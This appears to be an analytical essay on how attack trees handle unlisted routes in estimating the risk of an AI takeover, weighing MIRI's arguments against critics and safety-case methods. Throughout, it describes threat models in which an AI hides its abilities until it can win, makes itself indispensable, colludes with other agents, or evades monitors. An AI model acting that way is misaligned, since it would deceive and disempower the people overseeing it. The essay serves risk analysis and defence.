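Sotala's argument also does not require a superintelligence, because an AI system could be dangerous with only the abilities a takeover requires. He notes that someone with ordinary human intelligence could start a world war if they controlled a nuclear arsenal. Analysts can examine his alternatives one at a time, look for defences and change their estimates. But giving each alternative a small probability just because it is on the list would be the reverse multiple-stage fallacy.

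### Whether a working route exists

The first premise is almost certainly true, but it doesn't imply the second, because a list can be incomplete even if every route it omits is useless. The safe tree omits some methods that work, such as freezing the metal with liquid nitrogen, and some that don't, such as shouting at the lock.

MIRI supports the second premise by comparing a superintelligence's advantage over humans to a 21st-century army's advantage over an 11th-century one. An 11th-century commander listing the ways his army could lose would have left out artillery and aircraft, which nobody at the time could have listed. Working routes that nobody can list probably exist now too, unless people have already discovered nearly every technology that matters in a conflict.

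But the modern army in this comparison arrives with its weapons already made and has centuries of industry behind it. A superintelligence would have to design its weapons and then get someone or something to build them. This suggests two versions of the second premise. The weak version, which is hard to doubt, is that some physically possible series of actions would end human control. The strong version is that such a series starts with what the AI system has and doesn't depend on its opponents failing to respond. Only the strong version helps to show that r is high, and the history of technology supports it much less well than the weak one.

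Stronger searchers have found working attacks on heavily tested software and on superhuman Go programs. This is better evidence for the strong version because the attackers started with limited access. However, the evidence concerns programs, which cannot call for help or change their own rules during an attack.

### Knowledge that takes time to acquire

An attacker may be unable to find a route by thinking alone, because some of the facts it needs are unknown or impossible to calculate. The research group AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball. Each collision multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five, so after 12 bounces an initial error the size of an atom has grown as large as the disks the ball hits. No amount of intelligence would make the ball predictable for longer. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes Neil Lawrence's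 similar argument that uncertainty in forecasts builds up so quickly that the more distant future becomes impossible to compute.

Such limits rule out only some plans. Someone playing pinball doesn't need to predict 12 bounces, because he can use the flippers after each one. An attacker could likewise correct its plan as events unfold, or choose steps whose results don't depend on small details. MIRI expects this flexibility, and notes that Stockfish immediately changes its plans when an opponent interferes.

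Experiments are a more serious constraint. MIRI imagines a superintelligence as, at minimum, a nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people and make two hundred years of progress every week. But MIRI concedes that technology often requires tests, and that such a nation would not necessarily develop it 10,000 times as fast. For example, a project might take people ten years, with eight spent thinking and two waiting for experiments. At 10,000 times the speed, the thinking would take about seven hours, but the project would still take two years.

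MIRI replies that a fast thinker can find ways to need fewer tests. Space probe designers already plan carefully and run simulations because each real test is slow and expensive. If the superintelligence could avoid 90% of the waiting, the project would take about ten weeks. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares give similar replies, saying a superintelligence would extract more information from existing data, design technology with wide margins for error, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could speed things up greatly, but doubts that it would make the most ambitious inventions easy, especially for a system only moderately better than people.

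The disagreement is therefore about how much of the waiting a superintelligence could avoid, which probably varies between routes. A route through software may need few physical experiments, while one that relies on a new industrial technology may need many. If the slow routes are also the unlisted ones, the third premise is weaker for them than for listed routes.

### Carrying out the route before anyone stops it

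A plan that takes ten weeks gives people less time to notice it than one that takes two years. MIRI expects people not to notice at all, because a superintelligence would conceal its abilities and make itself "indispensable or undetectable" until it could win.

Otherwise unrelated routes may still share physical, industrial or human requirements. Any AI system needs electricity and working chips to keep control, and people currently run the power stations and factories that supply them. If it eliminated or antagonised those people before it could replace them, it would disable itself. As the bottleneck formula shows, such a requirement would limit r however many routes existed.

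Supporters can reply that the attacker could easily meet the requirement for human cooperation by being useful, so that people keep supplying what it needs until it no longer needs them. Several of Sotala's scenarios work like this. People hand over more and more decisions because the AI systems are profitable, and by the time they want to stop, too much depends on the systems.

Kraus lists several other obstacles. AI companies could make it harder for a system to steal a copy of itself, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI models could read a more capable system's memory and messages for signs of malice. Billions of people, and perhaps billions of other AI agents, might want to stop any one system from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to keep the other agents on their side, and that the agents could collude with each other instead.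 Kraus answers that people might be able to prevent widespread collusion without controlling the agents perfectly.

MIRI's remark that only one of many attempts has to work is correct only if the others don't expose it. Suppose that each attempt has a 10% chance of working, but that preparing it carries an independent 5% chance of discovery, and that one discovery ends them all. The chance of success with n attempts is then

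(1 − 0.9ⁿ) × 0.95ⁿ.

| Attempts | At least one would work | No discovery | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 95% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 60% | 39% |
| 20 | 88% | 36% | 31% |
| 50 | 99% | 8% | 8% |

All the attempts here depend on the same secrecy, and each extra attempt makes it harder to keep. A superintelligence might have a much lower chance of discovery than 5%, and could then prepare many more attempts. But the defenders' response to one discovery would matter as much as the number of routes.

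An AI system might also attempt a takeover with a low chance of success because waiting would lower the chance further. Sotala points out that this could happen if several systems are competing and each fears that another will act first. A system might also overestimate its chances. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a chess engine that judged a drawn position to be winning, although such engines easily beat every human. Failed attempts could do enormous damage, but they would also warn people about later ones.

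### Obstacles that nobody listed

Analysts who overlook routes presumably overlook obstacles too. A plan that looks workable may fail because of a safeguard, a rivalry or a shortage that the analyst didn't know about. Unlisted obstacles would lower the chances of success for both listed and unlisted routes, so an analyst who adds r for missing routes should also allow for missing obstacles.

The two kinds of omission don't cancel out, however, because an attacker can avoid an obstacle by taking another route. If the attacker has many routes, blocking some of them lowers r much less than a shared bottleneck would, so an analyst who appeals to unknown obstacles has to argue that most routes share them. A superintelligence would also foresee obstacles better than people would, although this wouldn't help if it had no way round them.

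MIRI rejects a cruder form of the symmetry objection, which holds that not knowing the details makes good outcomes as likely as bad ones. It compares this to thinking you have a 50% chance of winning the lottery because you will either win or lose. The comparison is fair, but it applies equally to anyone who concludes from the same ignorance that a takeover is likely. Both sides need evidence about how many of the possibilities they can't describe would favour the attacker.

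### Unlisted ways to survive

Philosophers have had a version of this dispute in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) reverses the usual procedure and lists the ways humanity could survive AI. AI systems may never become extremely powerful, either because the science is too hard (technical plateau) or because humanity bans the research (cultural plateau). Or they may become powerful without destroying humanity, because their goals prevent it (alignment) or because people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems (oversight).

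Destruction requires all four to fail, so it is an AND node. Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chance that each story fails, assuming that the earlier ones have already failed. If each has a 50% chance of success, the result is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%.

At a 10% chance of success each, the probability of destruction would be 66%, and at 90% each it would be 0.01%.

Omitting a way to survive makes the computed risk too high, the opposite of the error caused by omitting a route from an attack tree. In a commentary, Leonard Dung gives the example of many superhuman AI systems, all outside human control, that prevent each other from taking over. The original paper treated this as a special case of oversight, but Dung argues that the label doesn't matter if nobody considered the possibility when estimating the chance that oversight succeeds.

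He concludes that lists of survival stories give an upper bound on the risk and lists of destruction stories give a lower bound, and he recommends using both. Comparing them can also expose mistakes, since a lower bound of 10% and an upper bound of 6% can't both be right.

The bounds hold only if the estimates for the listed stories are sound. If an analyst overlooks an obstacle to a listed route, the lower bound may be too high. The upper bound has a similar weakness, since Cappelen and colleagues also leave out some ways for AI to cause disaster. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, asks for a wider range of mechanisms, including harms that build up gradually. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that their paper doesn't cover some failures, such as a nuclear war between countries racing to develop AI.

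### Whether a catch-all can have a probability

Cappelen and colleagues' original paper suggests that readers could add a category for "other survival stories". Dung considers this no solution, because nobody can estimate the probability of a set of scenarios without a concrete idea of what is in it. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, agrees. He gives the new category a 50% chance of success, which halves the risk from 6.25% to 3.125%. He then supposes that the category turns out to contain four stories. If each of them has a 50% chance of success, the risk falls to

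0.0625 × 0.5⁴ = 0.39%.

Since nobody knows how many stories the category contains, Grossi sees no sensible basis for giving it a number or even a range.

His example shows that it is unsafe to assign 50% to anything one knows nothing about, because the answer depends on how one divides the possibilities, but it doesn't show that every probability for the category is arbitrary. Someone with good reason to believe the first 50% could keep it after learning that there were four independent and equally likely stories. Each story would have about a 16% chance of success, and the overall risk would still be 3.125%.

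Grossi also notes that unknown stories may be connected to known ones in unknown ways, and uses the listed stories to show how much this can matter. If half of the methods of oversight depend on aligned AI systems, those methods will fail whenever alignment fails, which raises the chance that oversight fails from 50% to 75% and the overall risk from 6.25% to 9.4%. An unlisted defence could likewise fail if it relied on a listed one that had already failed.

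Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that the bound is much too high. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. The host can list the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, and guests rarely stay away for any other reason. The host's list is reliable because hosts have experience of many absent guests. Nobody has comparable experience of civilisations that survived superintelligence, so the comparison gives little reason to think that the four stories cover most of the possibilities.

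If Dung and Grossi are right about unlisted ways to survive, the same objection applies to the residual branch, which is also a set of undescribed possibilities connected in unknown ways to the listed ones. Yudkowsky and Soares could then no more say that r was close to 100% than an analyst could say that it was 1%. Even the weaker claim that r exceeds the total for the listed routes would need a lower limit on r, which Grossi's argument rules out.

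The objection is too strong if it excludes all evidence from outside the list. An estimate can also come from a record of similar cases, as with new rockets, or from a good argument about the process that produces the outcome. Takeovers have no such record, so the case for a high r depends on the argument about superior intelligence, which has the weaknesses described above.

Grossi suggests reporting the risk only conditionally, with one figure for each assumed value of the catch-all. The table of totals for the invented takeover tree already has this form, and it leaves r unspecified rather than setting it to zero.

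### Testing a claim about unnamed routes

The claim that an unlisted route exists is easy to confirm with one example but hard to disprove, because a failed search could always have missed something. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and argues that extinction caused by AI is so unlike past events that nobody can use them to predict its odds.

An unsuccessful search can still count as evidence, and Bayes' theorem shows how much. Suppose that someone thinks it 50% likely that a superintelligence would have a working unlisted route. If a search had an 80% chance of finding such a route, finding nothing would lower the probability to

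(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 17%.

If a search had only a 5% chance of finding an unlisted route, because the route was beyond human ability, finding nothing would lower the probability that the route exists only from 50% to 49%. Supporters of the argument believe that human searches are like this. They may well be right, but their belief also means that almost no evidence people could collect by themselves would count against the claim.

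Supporters of the claim could make it easier to test by making predictions about systems weaker than a superintelligence. One group could draw an attack tree for a realistic target, such as the procedures of a simulated company, and a more capable AI system could look for ways to reach the root. If successively stronger systems kept succeeding by routes outside the tree, this would support the second and third premises for that kind of target. If new routes became rare and most of them failed for the same reason, r should probably be lower. The result would not settle what happens when the gap in ability is much larger, but it would test a supporter's prediction that unlisted routes are plentiful.

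Other evidence could lower r without any search for routes. Engineers might show that every takeover has a physical requirement that is hard to meet in secret. Researchers could also measure how much experimental work AI systems avoid when they develop new technology. If even very capable systems needed most of the experiments, the attacker would need more time, and defenders would have more chances to notice.

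A lack of failed takeover attempts is harder to interpret. MIRI expects a superintelligence to hide until it can win, so on its view a quiet period is not reassuring. If Sotala is right that competing systems may act early, people would be more likely to see failed attempts before a successful one, and a long quiet period with many capable systems in use would be mildly reassuring.

### What the conclusion requires

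Because the first premise is safe, r depends on the other three. If p₂ is the probability of the second premise, p₃ that of the third given the second, and p₄ that of the fourth given both, then

r = p₂ × p₃ × p₄.

For r to exceed the 6.8% from the listed routes in the invented tree, the three probabilities need to be only about 41% each. For r to reach 90%, they need to be about 97% each. Someone who doubts every premise can therefore still conclude that unlisted routes matter more than the listed ones, but they would have to be nearly certain of all three premises to be confident in a takeover by an unlisted route.

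If the attacker can find the route by thinking, the third premise almost follows from the definition of a superintelligence. The second and fourth premises depend on the world as well as on the attacker. MIRI and its critics disagree mostly about whether a route exists from where the system starts and whether people or other systems can interrupt it, and the chess comparison doesn't settle either question.

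The 6.8% is also people's estimate for the listed routes, and a superintelligence would be better at those too. If it had a 60% chance of success by the listed routes, r would have to exceed 60% for unlisted routes to matter more, and the three probabilities would have to be at least 84% each. The total risk would be high either way, but concluding that unlisted routes dominate requires a further reason to believe that greater ability helps an attacker more with routes people have missed than with routes they already know.

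## What an incomplete tree can still be used for

An analyst who can't estimate r can't say how likely a superintelligence is to take over. They may still be able to use the tree to answer narrower questions, because some results don't depend on r and others hold for a wide range of its values.

### The total as a lower bound

Adding a missing route to an OR node can't lower its probability, so the 6.8% from the four listed routes in the invented takeover tree is a lower bound on the risk, whatever r is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar conclusion from a workshop with 22 experts, that many AI risk models may in effect give lower bounds because they cover only some scenarios. Lower bounds can help people find the main listed pathways and compare defences, but safety assurance needs an upper bound or a worst case.

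The bound holds only if the listed numbers are sound. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons to doubt such numbers: historical data are lacking, realistic tests are impractical, and analysts have trouble modelling how one step depends on another. The 6.8%, for example, is calculated as if the four routes were independent. An analyst who doesn't know how much the routes overlap can defend a lower bound of only 3%, the chance of the most likely route.

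Reviewers can catch some bad values. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) report that they sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, having falsified three of them along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. The test was small and covered only the values of listed steps, not whether he would notice a missing step.

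A lower bound can justify refusing a system but not approving it. If a government allows no system with more than a 5% chance of taking over, 6.8% is enough to refuse this one. If the limit is 10%, the total stays within it only if

1 − 0.932 × (1 − r) ≤ 0.10, so r ≤ 3.4%.

Anyone who approves the system is therefore claiming that r is at most 3.4%, and needs evidence from outside the tree to support that. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) includes "arguing from ignorance" among the common flaws in safety arguments. Its example is concluding that a drone's battery is healthy because it has never had a fault. Concluding that a system is safe because no listed route works is the same mistake.

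### Ranking routes and defences

The ranking of the listed routes doesn't depend on r either. The political route (3%) is more likely to succeed than the cyber route (2%), however many routes are missing. But the political route could be a large or tiny part of the total risk.

An incomplete tree can also rank defences that act only on listed routes. If a defence lowers the listed total by d, it lowers the whole risk by d × (1 − r), provided that r is independent and stays the same. The factor 1 − r is the same for every such defence, so their order doesn't change. Jackson and colleagues similarly note that two risk models might give very different estimates of the expected damage but still rank three defences in the same order, and that for some decisions agreement on the ranking may matter more than accuracy.

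The order can change if one of the defences also works against unlisted routes. Suppose defence A halves the chance of success by the political route, while defence B, a general improvement in monitoring, lowers r and each listed route's chance of success by a tenth.

| Residual probability r | Total without either defence | Reduction from A | Reduction from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.8% | 1.4 points | 0.7 points |
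| 10% | 16% | 1.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 50% | 53% | 0.7 points | 5.0 points |

A is better than B only if r is below about 8%. Models that leave out the unlisted routes would all rank A first, so their agreement would not be evidence that A is better.

### What it is worth to defend the listed routes

The next table shows the effect of defences that halve the listed total from 6.8% to 3.4% and leave r unchanged.

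| Residual probability r | Total before | Total after | Points removed | Share of the total removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.8% | 3.4% | 3.4 | 50% |
| 1% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 3.4 | 44% |
| 10% | 16% | 13% | 3.1 | 19% |
| 50% | 53% | 52% | 1.7 | 3% |
| 90% | 91% | 90% | 0.3 | 0.4% |

As r rises, the share of the total risk that the defences remove falls much faster than the number of percentage points they remove. At r = 50%, they remove only 3% of the total risk, but that is still 1.7 percentage points, half of what they would remove if r were zero. Reducing the chance of a permanent takeover by that much could be worth a great deal.

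Whether halving the listed total is worth the cost depends on what else the defenders could do with the money. Lowering r from 50% to 48% would remove 1.9 points, slightly more than halving the listed total would. But defenders may not know how to lower r by two points, whereas they can use the tree to see where to start on the listed routes.

The result is worse for the defenders if the attacker makes one attempt by the best available route. If the best unlisted route has a 1% chance of success, halving the chance of every listed route lowers the attacker's chance from 3% to 1.5%. If the best unlisted route has a 3% chance or more, the same defences don't lower the attacker's chance at all.

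### When the attacker goes elsewhere

These figures also assume that r stays the same when the listed routes become harder. If an attacker can try only a few routes, closing a listed one may divert it to another, provided it learns of the closure in time and has an alternative that is nearly as good. An attacker who can try every route would have tried the others anyway, so closing one removes one of its chances to succeed.

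Murray and colleagues represent part of this with a "CHOICE" gate, for steps where picking one method rules out the others, for example because of the risk of exposure. If defenders block the preferred method, the attacker switches to the next best. The model shows this switch only if it includes the next best method.

When r is high, even a slight diversion can cancel the benefit. A rise in r from 1% to 4.5% cancels the effect of halving the listed total, as does a rise from 50% to just 51.8%. Diversion can still help the defenders if the new route takes longer, costs more or is easier to notice. But Jackson and colleagues point out that most current risk models describe a likely attack against a fixed defence, although attackers and defenders respond to each other, sometimes within a single attack.

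### Splits that leave nothing out

An attack tree can include unknown routes if we divide its root so that every possible route falls under some heading. Shostack suggests "people, process and technology" as a starting point, but some routes might fall outside that list. Dividing the root into a condition and its negation covers every route. For example, a takeover either needs some person's cooperation or it doesn't. Similarly, an attacker opens the safe either with the combination or without it, so the liquid nitrogen belongs under "without" even if nobody has thought of it.

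This split only moves the ignorance down a level, because the analyst still has to give "without the combination" a value. If he works it out from picking, cutting and improper installation, he has left out the liquid nitrogen again. The split helps only if he can judge that heading as a whole, which Murray and colleagues think experts can often do. Someone estimating whether a state's hackers will get into a network can draw on a general sense of how such attempts turn out, whereas any list of specific methods will miss some. So they don't split a step if choosing the parts would introduce more error than leaving it whole.

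Records of attacks may also fit broad headings better than narrow ones. *Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information* (Buldas, Gadyatskaya and colleagues, 2018) notes that a company may know how often criminals copy bank cards but not how often they use a particular technique. Its method lets analysts enter the broader figure higher up the tree, and can identify values that contradict each other. The method is designed for missing values, but a contradiction could also be a sign of a missing branch. If the recorded chance of success under a heading is 5% and the listed methods account for only 3%, either the listed values are too low or unlisted methods have about a 2% chance of success.

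Takeovers have no such record, so the probability of "without anyone's cooperation" would be a guess. It might well be too low, since the students in the car experiment assigned too little probability to a heading whose contents weren't listed.

An exhaustive split can also miss a route if its headings are vague. Suppose one analyst takes the routes into the safe that go through people, and another takes the rest. The first thinks of bribes, blackmail and threats. The second assumes that anything involving a person is the first analyst's job. Neither lists eavesdropping, in which someone reveals the combination without meaning to help. They could avoid this by defining the first heading as "at least one step depends on what a person does". For a takeover, however, that heading might cover nearly every route, so the split would give little guidance about where to look.

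### Trees of what every route needs

An analyst can list conditions that every route to the root must meet, instead of listing the routes themselves. The root is then an AND node, and a defence that blocks one condition stops unlisted routes as well as listed ones. If the conditions are necessary, the chance that all of them hold is an upper bound on the risk, because meeting them may not be enough to reach the root.

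*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) divides the risk into three factors: a motive that differs from what people intended, the capability to cause harm, and the ability to continue despite monitoring. Suppose that an analyst gives them probabilities of 60%, 50% and 40%, each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The risk by all routes together could then be no more than

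0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12, or 12%.

But a system doesn't have to evade monitoring if the people watching it don't object, as in some of Sotala's scenarios, where they willingly hand over decisions. If the third factor isn't necessary, the upper bound rises to 30%.

In Scientific American, a researcher at RAND, a research organisation, lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to hide its actions for long enough and persuade people to help, and the ability to carry on without people. The RAND team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four was missing.

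A commenter on *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to the team's report, argues that a system that had already gained control over people could choose among many methods and take its time. Such a system might no longer need to hide, although it might have needed secrecy to gain control. The RAND list is also unsuitable for a takeover tree, because two of its four requirements may not apply. A system could take over without wanting extinction, and while people still ran its power stations. An analyst who reused the list would get too low an upper bound.

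*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) divides a rapid catastrophe into a chain of six conditions, the first of which is that a superintelligence exists. It also describes two pathways that start later in the chain. Preventing a superintelligence would therefore block the full chain but leave the other two pathways open.

Each of these exceptions is an unlisted route around a condition, so even a tree of necessary conditions may need a residual branch. But a doubtful bottleneck can still be worth defending. Suppose r is 50%, which makes the total 53%, and a new defence has a 50% chance of stopping the attacker whichever route they take, unless they have a way round it.

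| Chance that the attacker has a way round | Total risk | Points removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27% | 27 |
| 30% | 35% | 19 |
| 90% | 51% | 2.7 |
| 100% | 53% | 0 |

Even if the attacker has a 90% chance of bypassing this defence, it removes more of the risk than halving the listed total does at the same r, but it would still be a poor reason to call the system safe.

### Layers of defence and alarms that respond to effects

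Defence in depth means using several defences, so that one can work if another fails. The layers help against unlisted routes if they don't depend on knowing the method of attack. If three layers each let through 20% of attempts, 0.8% of attempts get past all three when the layers fail independently, but 20% do when whatever defeats one layer also defeats the others.

Jackson and colleagues think an AI system's abilities are probably closely connected. A model that is good at writing malicious software is likely to be good at avoiding detection too, although most current risk models treat such abilities as independent. For a superintelligence, the result could be closer to 20% than to 0.8%. It could also be higher than 20%, since designers can test their layers only against weaker attackers.

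Defenders can also watch for the effects of an attack instead of its method. An alarm that sounds when the safe's door opens would work whether the thief picked the lock, stole the combination or threatened the owner. It would miss a thief who cut through the back. An alarm that weighed the contents would catch that thief, but not one who photographed a document without lifting it. Choosing an effect to watch for relies on another assumption about what every route must involve, and that assumption can fail in the same way.

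To detect a takeover, defenders might look for people losing the ability to overrule a system, or for unexplained growth in the resources it controls. Both can also happen for ordinary commercial reasons, so some alarms would be false. Timing the alarm is harder. The clearest sign of a takeover is that people can no longer reverse it, but by then an alarm is useless. An earlier sign gives people time to act, but an attacker is more likely to be able to succeed without producing it.

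### Unlisted routes as doubts in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Reviewers look for defeaters, which are conditions that would undermine one of its claims and are often phrased with "unless". In an example from Gohar and colleagues, a drone's battery has enough charge for the flight, unless its monitor is uncalibrated. Similarly, a safety case based on an attack tree could claim that a system cannot take over, and a defeater would be "unless it has a route that nobody listed".

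Recording even a vague doubt gives people something to follow up. Leong, Kelly and Alexander (2017), in *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems*, imagine a junior engineer at a meeting before a flight trial who worries that the pilot could be distracted, but keeps quiet because he isn't sure it matters. Leong and colleagues drew on more than 30 safety-related topics to make a checklist of possible causes, so that people can record a possibility before they fully understand it. They warn against relying on the checklist too much, because it can't contain every cause. Gohar and colleagues, who sorted published defeaters into seven categories, caution that a list drawn from existing work may reinforce familiar doubts and miss new ones.

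*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a doubt of this kind in a safety case: an AI system may use strategies with no human equivalent, so comparing its abilities with a person's could understate the risk. The paper leaves some doubts open and says this is not evidence that the case will fail. An earlier Google DeepMind case relied on the model's inability to cause harm, while the new case also relies heavily on controls. That is why the paper treats many doubts as less serious than they were for the earlier case. This is reasonable if the controls would work against any strategy, but an unexpected strategy might defeat them too.

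*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) is stricter. The DeepMind case concerns scheming, where a model secretly pursues goals that its developers don't share. DeepMind called the doubts it had identified important but still expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers would let a doubt remain only if somebody had assessed its risk, communicated it and accepted it, and they would not accept the risks of a case with unmitigated doubts. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives the decision to a "risk owner", who either accepts a remaining risk or spends more on reducing it.

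Assessing the risk is difficult. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases, doesn't explain how to do it. The engineer has to judge how a doubt would affect the rest of the argument, how likely it is to matter and what harm could follow. For an unlisted takeover route, that likelihood is r. The safety case shows that an estimate of r is missing but can't supply one. The strict rule would then block approval until somebody could show that r was low, which seems right for a system capable of a permanent takeover. It is also hard to see who could act as the risk owner when everyone would bear the risk.

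### How current AI risk models treat missing routes

The methodology by Murray and colleagues comes close to having a residual branch. It uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events and the probabilities that connect them. These networks normally have a "leak" term for causes outside the model. At an OR node, the leak serves the same purpose as a residual branch. At an AND node, it can represent the chance that something happens even though a listed requirement was not met, for example because the system never needed to evade monitoring. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the leak is important and don't claim to have included every path to success, but they set it to zero at both kinds of node to keep their first version simple.

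Their choice of scenarios leaves out other routes. For cyber attacks, they combine types of attacker, target and method in 560 ways and select a small set. They prefer plausible combinations with a history of use, and add a few new ones. They accept that this favours familiar attacks, but think it may be justified for the next 12 months, because new kinds of scenario are probably a fairly small part of the risk.

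That is plausible for criminals who use AI to help with attacks they already know, but much less so for a system more capable than any attacker on record. Murray and colleagues also report ranges instead of single figures, but the ranges reflect only experts' uncertainty about the listed values, so a missing scenario would not widen them.

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) maps one example pathway for each of six catastrophic risks, including sudden and gradual loss of control, and acknowledges that there may be other pathways. Because the pathways have no probabilities, readers can't mistake their total for the whole risk, but they also can't use them to tell whether the missing pathways matter more than the listed ones.

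Jackson and colleagues want researchers to develop ways to measure how much of the risk a model covers, and to say whether its result is a low, central or high estimate. Calling a total a lower bound would be better than letting readers assume it is complete. With very little extra work, analysts could also give the total for several values of the leak, much as the first table for the invented takeover tree does for several values of r.

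### Which attackers a tree can still describe

Attack trees may be useful only against attackers no more capable than the analysts. Jackson and colleagues provide some support for this view. They note that traditional risk analysis assumes people can broadly identify failures in advance, and that this assumption fits AI systems in open-ended settings poorly. For ordinary criminals, analysts can also use past attacks and long searches to judge how much they have missed.

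But a tree's usefulness doesn't depend only on how capable the attacker is. Anderson's million-bugs example shows that even a weaker attacker can find something the defender missed. A tree drawn for human attackers still provides a lower bound for a superintelligence with the same goal, resources and opportunities, since it could do anything the humans could.

Some results from a tree don't depend on the list being complete. A lower bound above the acceptable limit is a sufficient reason to stop, and a tree of necessary conditions can reveal a bottleneck without naming any route. The case for a high r has this form too, because its last three premises are the children of an AND node. A more sceptical view, that a tree has no use at all against a superintelligence, rejects even these results. MIRI's claim about a hundred foreseen attacks gives some support to this view. The best practical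 argument for it is that the tree does harm if readers remember 6.8% and forget the warning that came with it, as they may.

The remaining view is that analysts can use trees for every attacker as long as they state the residual. As Grossi suggests, they can report the total conditional on r instead of choosing a single value for r. For a superintelligence, an honest range for the total might run from 6.8% to nearly 100%. Such a range can't justify approving the system, but people could then argue about whether anyone has evidence that r is low enough.
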